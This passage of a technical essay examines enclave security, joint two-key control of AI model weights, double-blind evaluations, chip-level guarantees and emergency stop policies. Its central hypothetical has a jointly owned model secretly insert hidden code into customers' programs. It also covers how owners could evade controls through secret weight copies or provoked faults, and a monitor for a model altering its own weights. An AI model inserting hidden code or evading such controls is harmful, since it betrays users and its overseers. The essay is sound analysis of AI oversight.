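| Splitting secrets across several hardware types | Works unless one method breaks all of them | Works if different companies host them | Works if the vendors are independent |
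| Checking where the machine is | Works if the key came from an unlisted machine | Fails | Fails if the vendor forges the machine's identity |
| Signers inspecting machines | Works if approvals name the machine's own key | Works until the host tampers after the visit | Stops forged reports but not harmful firmware |
| Destroying secrets | Works only before the theft | Fails if the host keeps a sealed copy | Works only before the theft |

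One approach is to use several hardware types, as Signal's withdrawn SVR3 did. If each of three independent types has a 2% chance of failing in a given year ($h$ = 2%), the chance that all three fail in the same year is 0.0008%. TEE.fail casts doubt on the independence, because the same cheap equipment worked against SGX, TDX and SEV-SNP. If a single method has a 1% chance of breaking all three types, the combined risk is at least 1%. Amazon's Nitro has a further drawback, because AWS both designs the platform and hosts the machines, which removes the separation that Schneier describes.

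Location checks address the physical attacks most directly. In Sakurai's design, an organisation issues a certificate for the identity number of each processor it guards, and a relying party compares that number with the one in the attestation. An attestation signed with a key stolen from a machine in someone's garage fails this check, because the vendor's certificate ties the key to that machine's number. The check added about 5 milliseconds on Intel TDX. The organisation can also withdraw a certificate itself instead of waiting for the vendor.

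The Proof of Cloud Alliance keeps a shared register of processors and their locations. Intel and AMD have their own versions, but Intel's covers only Intel processors and AMD's is mainly for cloud companies. Alliance members may inspect a machine in person, and a majority must vote to add it. This makes additions slower, but several organisations would have to be wrong or dishonest for a bad machine to be added.

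All of these checks require trusting whoever runs the data centre. Sakurai explicitly excludes attackers with physical access to the organisation's machines. Checking that a server is in a large company's data centre gives good evidence that a hobbyist isn't tampering with it, but no evidence that the company isn't, and the company is the attacker in Fabricked.

**Inspection by signers** avoids relying on the host's word, at least on the day of the visit. An inspector can find an interposer that is still attached, but cannot tell whether somebody used one last month to copy the attestation key. The signers should therefore also have the machine's keys replaced. In *How to recover trust in Intel TDX platform* (Elod), a customer asks Intel whether replacing the keys, a physical audit and a locked enclosure would together restore trust after a leak. This plan is sensible for a custody company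 with three servers but impractical for an AI service with thousands.

Signal's preferred remedy is to destroy the secrets, which suits data that users can supply again. The timing is difficult because the first public sign of an attack may come after the theft. The custody company has to move the money before destroying the key, or every customer would be locked out for good.

### The EFF's objection to enclaves for private messages

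In September 2026 the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a US digital rights group, criticised the use of enclaves to add AI features to encrypted chats. In *Secure Messaging and AI Remain In Conflict Despite the Promise of TEEs*, Portnoy and Klosowski (2026) explain that end-to-end encryption helps give users a mathematical guarantee that the messaging company cannot read their messages. They are less concerned about AI that runs entirely on the phone, but they question whether enclaves solve the privacy problem when the AI runs on a company's server.

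*AI and Secure Messaging Don't Mix*, an article by the technologist dkg for the American Civil Liberties Union, calls the foundations of confidential cloud computing "shaky", especially against an adversary as powerful as Meta. The hardware findings support this. According to *The Day the Provider Stopped Reading Your Chats* (2026), WhatsApp's service runs on AMD's SEV-SNP and Nvidia's protected GPUs. The company that operates those servers is in the position an attacker needs to use Fabricked. AMD's update closes that hole, but users were unprotected during the months before AMD released it.

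The best reply is that, for this task, an enclave should be compared with an ordinary server rather than with end-to-end encryption. As Schneier points out, a cloud server generally needs unencrypted data to do anything useful with it, unless it uses expensive special techniques. Someone who wants a long chat summarised, but whose phone is too weak to do it, has to choose between an ordinary server and an enclave. An employee with the right permissions can read the text on an ordinary server, whereas to read it in an enclave the company would have to exploit a hardware flaw or release harmful code, breaking its public promise. A former WhatsApp engineer, in Code Like Girl's *How WhatsApp Built Cloud AI Without Breaking Its Biggest Promise?*, describes this as replacing "we promise not to look" with "we cannot look".

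"Cannot" is too strong after Fabricked, but enclaves still improve on an ordinary server. Miller (2026), in *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference*, adds that public logs of code and attestations let outside auditors check later what ran on a given day. However, a report forged with a genuine key looks like any other log entry. Miller also mentions a recent test in which a researcher planted fake secrets in prompts and watched for anyone using them. Afterwards, the AI gateway OpenRouter disconnected three providers, apparently including Phala, which runs only enclave-based services.

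The reply answers the EFF for people who would otherwise send their text to an ordinary server, but not for people whose messages would otherwise have stayed on the participants' phones. For the second group, the enclave adds a risk. The EFF holds that AI features must not lower the existing security of encrypted chats and that users need an accessible way to turn those features off. An opt-in setting protects the person who controls it, but a group chat member who asks for a summary also sends the other members' messages to the server, and those members may never have agreed to trust AMD, Nvidia or Meta with them.

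## Emergency powers over jointly controlled AI systems

Two organisations that own an AI model together could hold it in enclaves so that neither can run or change it alone. They have to protect the model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, which determine how it behaves. Anyone with a readable copy of the weights can run the model without permission, so joint control works only if every readable copy is inside an enclave running code that both owners have approved.

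### Weights that need two keys

Suppose two companies train a model inside an enclave. The enclave generates an encryption key $K$ and a random number $K_A$ of the same length, and computes

$$K_B = K \oplus K_A$$

where $\oplus$ compares two numbers bit by bit and gives 1 wherever they differ. It sends $K_A$ to one company's key server and $K_B$ to the other's, then stores the encrypted weights on an ordinary disk. Each half alone is a random number that reveals nothing about $K$.

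To start the model again, a new enclave sends its attestation to both key servers. Each server checks that the measurement is on its own company's list, then encrypts its half of the key for that enclave. The enclave combines the halves and decrypts the weights in protected memory. A corrected program therefore gets the weights only after both companies have approved its measurement.

Each company can veto a start or a change, but neither can stop a model that is already running, because the enclave no longer needs the key servers. Each company can also make the stored copy useless by deleting its half of the key. The companies have to decide beforehand whether a running enclave must keep receiving their consent, and what it should do if one of them stops responding.

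The AI company Anthropic has described a single-owner design that could be extended in this way. In Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* (2025), only a small program called a loader can decrypt the model weights. The loader accepts only programs signed by Anthropic's build server, which is meant to guarantee that several engineers have reviewed them. As with PALÆMON, a separate key server releases the decryption keys, so whoever runs that server decides which code to trust. Anthropic says it is also exploring independent key servers run by other parties. It describes all this as early research and does not promise a product.

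The owners must also account for every earlier copy of the model's weights. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) notes that the owner of a dangerous model may want to isolate the weights from the start of training, so that not even the owner can read them directly, and warns that insecure backups may defeat this protection. A company that trained the model on its own servers and then moved it into enclaves could promise to delete the original, but attestation would not prove that it had.

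### What organisations have run so far

Commercial services already decrypt models only inside attested machines. Nvidia's *Architecture Summary* describes a design in which a model provider supplies encrypted weights and a key service releases the key once the hardware and software pass attestation. Cohere, an AI company, offers a service that, according to its *Security Model*, should prevent the cloud provider, the model's supplier and Cohere itself from reading a customer's prompts.

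These services protect secrets but do not divide control. Nvidia's *Trust & Threat Model* says the operator "stays trusted for availability", so customers still depend on the operator to keep the service running. The design also does not protect against a compromised administrator of the key service. Joint owners would need to replace that administrator with two parties who must both agree.

Tests of AI models come closer to joint control. An evaluator wants to hide its questions so that the developer cannot train the model on them, while the developer wants to hide the weights. In 2024 the non-profit OpenMined tried an enclave for this purpose with Anthropic and the UK's AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute). *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, reports that both sides reviewed and signed all the code before the enclave ran it. They used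 GPT-2, an old public model, in place of secret weights and five rows of a public biology dataset in place of secret questions.

The test took 28 minutes and 3 seconds with everyone on the same call. Moving the data, running the model and returning the results took 71 seconds. People spent nearly 27 minutes agreeing on a small computation that nobody opposed, so rivals who must both approve an urgent repair would probably need much longer.

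In August 2026, Google DeepMind announced the first such test of a proprietary model (Isaac, Messing and Lum, *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, 2026). *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) gives the technical details. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) and Singapore's AI Safety Institute evaluated Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. AVERI used questions that no model had processed, from the benchmark organisation MLCommons.

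The procedure requires both parties to approve code before the enclave runs it. A party may black out parts of its code that contain trade secrets if a checking tool confirms that those parts call only approved functions, none of which can send data out. The party that hosts the enclave has one extra power, to turn it off.

Trask and colleagues openly list where the pilot fell short of this design:

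- Removing Google's proprietary functions from the model's software would have taken too much work, so the evaluators could not inspect all the code or check it against the list. AVERI knew this and accepted it.
- Outsiders cannot reproduce the individual builds of the enclave's operating system, because each build uses private signing keys.
- Google's own services sign and verify the attestation.

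Google also owned the model and the cloud it ran on. Trask and colleagues argue that an enclave is safe as long as the cloud provider and the chip manufacturer do not collude, but here the evaluators were trying to hide their questions from the cloud provider. A neutral host would have made the test more convincing.

OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* accurately describes the pilot as mutual protection of confidential assets. Google kept its own copy of the weights, so even a perfect version of the pilot would have given the evaluators a say over one computation and no control over Gemini. The pilot shows that two organisations can agree on code and share an enclave for a short time, but it provides no evidence of how rivals would behave if they had to share a model for years and one of them wanted to stop it.

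### Guarantees built into AI chips

An enclave can block unapproved code, but it cannot stop its owner from running other code on another chip. A proposal for flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEG, would put the rules into the AI chips themselves. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) introduce it in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, the first of three papers commissioned by ARIA, a British research funding agency.

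A flexHEG chip would have a small "guarantee processor" that monitors what the AI chip computes. The processor would sit inside a casing that reveals tampering or responds to it by disabling the chip. The processor could, for example, block the training of a model above a certain size until the model passed a safety test. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) explains how the parties to an agreement could change such rules later.

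The processor accepts new firmware if $k$ of $n$ named parties have signed it. The published pseudo-code computes a hash of the firmware, ignores signatures from anyone else and repeated signatures from the same party, and stops counting at $k$. It doesn't check a version number or an expiry date, so on its own it would accept an old release again. Petrie and Aarne list protection against this kind of rollback as a separate requirement for the processor.

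They suggest different thresholds for different changes, such as a large majority to replace the whole system and a smaller one to adjust a number within a fixed range. An update may also change who can approve later updates and how many must agree, which lets the parties replace a signer or admit a member. It also lets $k$ parties rewrite the rule that protects the other $n-k$, just as EConfidante's special signers could approve a successor with a different rule.

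A chip's owner may not want to install a firmware update that adds a restriction. To enforce the update, the parties can make each chip require a regularly renewed licence that states the oldest acceptable firmware version. Without a valid licence, the chip stops, much as EConfidante's agents do without their leases. If a licence lasts three months, an owner can ignore an urgent update until it expires. Petrie and Aarne suggest that the chip could time the licence with a secure clock or by counting its working cycles, but with a cycle counter an owner could secretly leave chips idle and save the unused cycles for later.

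Some parties may join an agreement only if others can never impose certain rules on them. Petrie and Aarne therefore discuss commitments never to deploy some kinds of update. These commitments require a part of the code that nobody can change. One option is a minimal fallback version that nobody can revoke and that partly throttles the chip. It has to restrict the chip enough to give the agreement force while allowing enough use to protect the owner.

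They warn of a major downside, which is that nobody can repair a security flaw in the fallback without the users' cooperation. Suppose the fallback allows any computation on groups of up to 16 chips, and an owner discovers how to make 1,000 such groups work as one. That owner would have a strong incentive to refuse the repair, and the fallback was designed to make refusal possible.

*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025), the companion paper on treaties, covers disagreements between the parties. In its basic scheme, every major state or bloc must sign any change to the rules. Each version of the rules expires after, say, three months, but a majority can extend the current one. Without the majority's power to extend, a single state could threaten to withhold its signature until every chip in the world locked. This would be most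 dangerous if that state had secretly found a way around the restrictions on its own chips, because its refusal to sign would then disable only its rivals' chips.

If one signature is enough to extend a version, a state can publicly agree to a stricter version, secretly extend the old one, and keep using it in a hidden data centre. Aarne and Petrie suggest keeping each state's signing key in a device that numbers everything it signs, which would prevent the state from approving two conflicting versions. They leave the details to further research.

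They also consider embracing the veto, because a technology with risks for everyone should advance only with everyone's consent. This would be more feasible if a veto stopped only research and left the system working for hospitals and other users. The argument is persuasive for research, where a delay may do little harm, but limiting the veto to research requires chips that can distinguish it from ordinary use.

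The flexHEG papers are a design and a research plan. Petrie and Aarne mention a prototype that measures a chip's power consumption, and estimate that deployment could take two to four years if integration proved easy. Help from chipmakers would make deployment much faster but may be hard to get, since Nvidia has publicly rejected kill switches in its products.

### Two rival owners and a model that misbehaves

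Suppose two rival developers, Alder and Birch, jointly own a model that writes software for customers of both. They trained it inside enclaves and split its key as described above, and each hosts half the servers. Before every batch of work, each enclave reads any orders and the time from a shared ledger that neither company controls, so neither host can hide an order from its machines.

At six o'clock one Friday evening, Alder's engineers discover that the model has begun to insert hidden code into customers' programs. They call Birch, but nobody answers. Alder cannot tell whether Birch's staff are unreachable, suspect a trick, or prefer to let the model keep earning money.

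The two companies could have written any of four stop policies in advance. All four require both companies' signatures for new code, so Alder alone can at most pause the model.

| Policy | What Alder can do on Friday | The model on Tuesday if Birch is still silent |
|---|---|---|
| No override | Switch off its own servers | Running at Birch, with the fault |
| Either party may stop it | Pause every enclave | Paused |
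| A neutral third signer breaks ties | Ask the signer to agree to a pause | Paused or running, as the signer decided |
| A stop that lapses after three days unless both renew it | Pause every enclave until Monday evening | Running everywhere, with the fault |

**With no override,** a false alarm achieves nothing by itself, because nobody has to react to it. The company willing to ignore a real alarm gains. Alder can protect its own customers by switching off its servers, but that erases the weights from the servers' memory, and Alder cannot restart them without Birch's half of the key. Meanwhile, Birch can keep selling the service and demand a larger share of the profits before it helps.

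Birch could also provoke the emergency by posing as a customer and sending Alder's servers inputs that make the model misbehave, then waiting for Alder to act responsibly. The policy therefore has a serious defect. It rewards the less careful owner, even though it looks neutral because both owners have the same veto.

**If either party may stop the model,** Alder can end the harm within minutes. The incentive now runs the other way, because a stop hurts whichever company depends more on the model. Let $\ell$ be what a company loses per day while the model is paused, $c$ what it gains per day from customers who switch to its other products, and $T$ the length of the pause in days. If others can prove the fraud with probability $q$ and the penalty is $F$, faking an emergency pays when

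$$T\,(c-\ell) > q\,F$$

Suppose a pause costs Alder \$1 million a day but brings it \$1.5 million a day from Birch's customers, who move to a smaller model that Alder owns alone. If there is a 20% chance that a false alarm is proved false, and the penalty is \$20 million, the expected penalty is \$4 million. With these invented figures, Alder profits from a false alarm if the pause lasts more than eight days. If ending the pause also requires both signatures, Alder can make it last as long as it likes by withholding its own.

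Provoking a real fault is safer for the cheat than inventing one, because the evidence of the fault is genuine. If the chance of proving the cheating falls to 5%, the expected penalty is only \$1 million, and a pause of just over two days is enough to make cheating profitable.

**A neutral signer** makes false alarms harder because Alder has to convince someone who doesn't profit from the pause. If the signer rejects three out of four false alarms, even a 30-day pause is worth only \$3.75 million to Alder on average, slightly less than the expected penalty. Moving from 2-of-2 to 2-of-3 also makes deadlock much less likely, by the earlier arithmetic.

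The signer must be able to examine the model. It could run its own tests in an enclave, as AVERI did with Gemini, but the enclave will run them only if both owners have approved the code, and Birch isn't answering. The owners should therefore approve a set of diagnostic tests in advance, along with a way for the signer to add private questions. Otherwise the signer would have to rely on the evidence Alder chooses to show.

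A company can exploit this policy by deceiving, bribing or delaying the signer. If a company provokes a fault, an honest test will confirm it, because the model really does misbehave. If Birch wants to keep the model running, it can distract the signer by raising the alarm about something else. The signer's key should work only for pauses, because if it also carried a vote on new code, a dishonest signer and either company could together take the weights.

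**A stop that lapses** limits how much a party can gain by cheating. In the example, a three-day stop brings Alder \$1.5 million, far less than the \$4 million expected penalty. The limit is less effective if Alder can choose when the stop happens. During a Birch product launch, the gain from switching customers might be \$3 million a day, and a three-day stop would then be worth \$6 million.

The owners must also limit repeated stops, or Alder could order a new one every Monday evening. Suppose each company gets one solo stop every 90 days. Birch could then provoke a minor fault, wait for Alder to use its stop, and have almost three months in which Alder could not act alone. A lapsing stop also helps anyone who wants a real fault to continue, since they only need to keep Birch silent until Monday evening. An outside attacker exploiting the hidden code could try to do this by disrupting Birch's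 communications.

No single policy handles both a false alarm and a partner that doesn't respond well. It would probably be better to combine policies, so that either company can pause the model for three days, the neutral signer can extend the pause after testing the model, and only both companies together can change the code. Alder could then pause the model on Friday without waiting for anyone, and would have the weekend to reach either Birch or the signer.

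If neither of them answers, the default the owners chose decides what happens. A model that can damage customers' software would be safer left paused after the third day, even though this lets a cheat extend the pause by keeping the signer away. If hospitals rely on the model every hour, a long pause could do more harm than the fault, and the owners might reasonably choose to let it resume with fewer functions.

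In all these cases, a stop should pause the model and leave the machines running. If Alder's order shut down every enclave, the only remaining weights would be the encrypted copies. If Birch then proved to be bankrupt and its half of the key was lost, nobody could decrypt those copies, and the model would be permanently lost because of a three-day precautionary stop.

### Copies and alarms that the enclave cannot check

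A stop order stops only the copies inside enclaves that enforce the policy. Alder may have kept a backup from early in training, or someone may have extracted the weights through one of the hardware attacks described earlier. An outsider could also try to reconstruct the model from its answers, a threat that Pattern Labs and Anthropic say designers must defend against.

A secret copy also changes the incentives. If the copy spares Alder the daily loss of \$1 million, Alder gains the full \$1.5 million a day from a false alarm, or \$4.5 million from even the three-day stop. Cheating then becomes profitable under the policy meant to make it unprofitable. Aarne and Petrie's concern about states applies here too, since a party that has escaped the restrictions benefits whenever they tighten for everyone else.

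Chips with flexHEG could refuse to run unapproved copies of a model, but older chips without it would still run them. Aarne and Petrie note that compromising a single device might be enough to extract a powerful model from the protected system.

An enclave also cannot observe whether an emergency is real. It can check who signed the messages it receives, but the hidden code in the example does its damage on customers' computers, outside the enclave. Aarne and Petrie similarly point out that a computation on a chip may look harmless, because misuse often depends on what people do with the result.

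The developers can have the enclave check for narrower signs of trouble. Anthropic mentions that a loader might require a signature from a safety classifier, a program that judges whether a request or answer is dangerous, before running the model. This check could catch many faults without waiting for Birch. But if it can also pause the whole service, a rival who learns what triggers it can cause a pause at will. It would be safer to let the classifier block individual answers and let people decide whether to stop the model.

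Trask and colleagues speculate that if a model tried to alter its own weights or surroundings, the enclave's hash would no longer match and the machine would halt at once. Attestation alone would not halt the machine, because later changes in memory do not alter the attested hash. The developers would have to write and test a separate monitor that detects such changes and stops the model.

A signed log can help settle part of the dispute between Alder and Birch. If the enclave signs each input together with the model's answer, Alder can prove that the model produced the hidden code in response to a particular request. The neutral signer can repeat the request and see whether the fault recurs. But the log identifies the customer only by an account, and Birch may have opened that account under another name.
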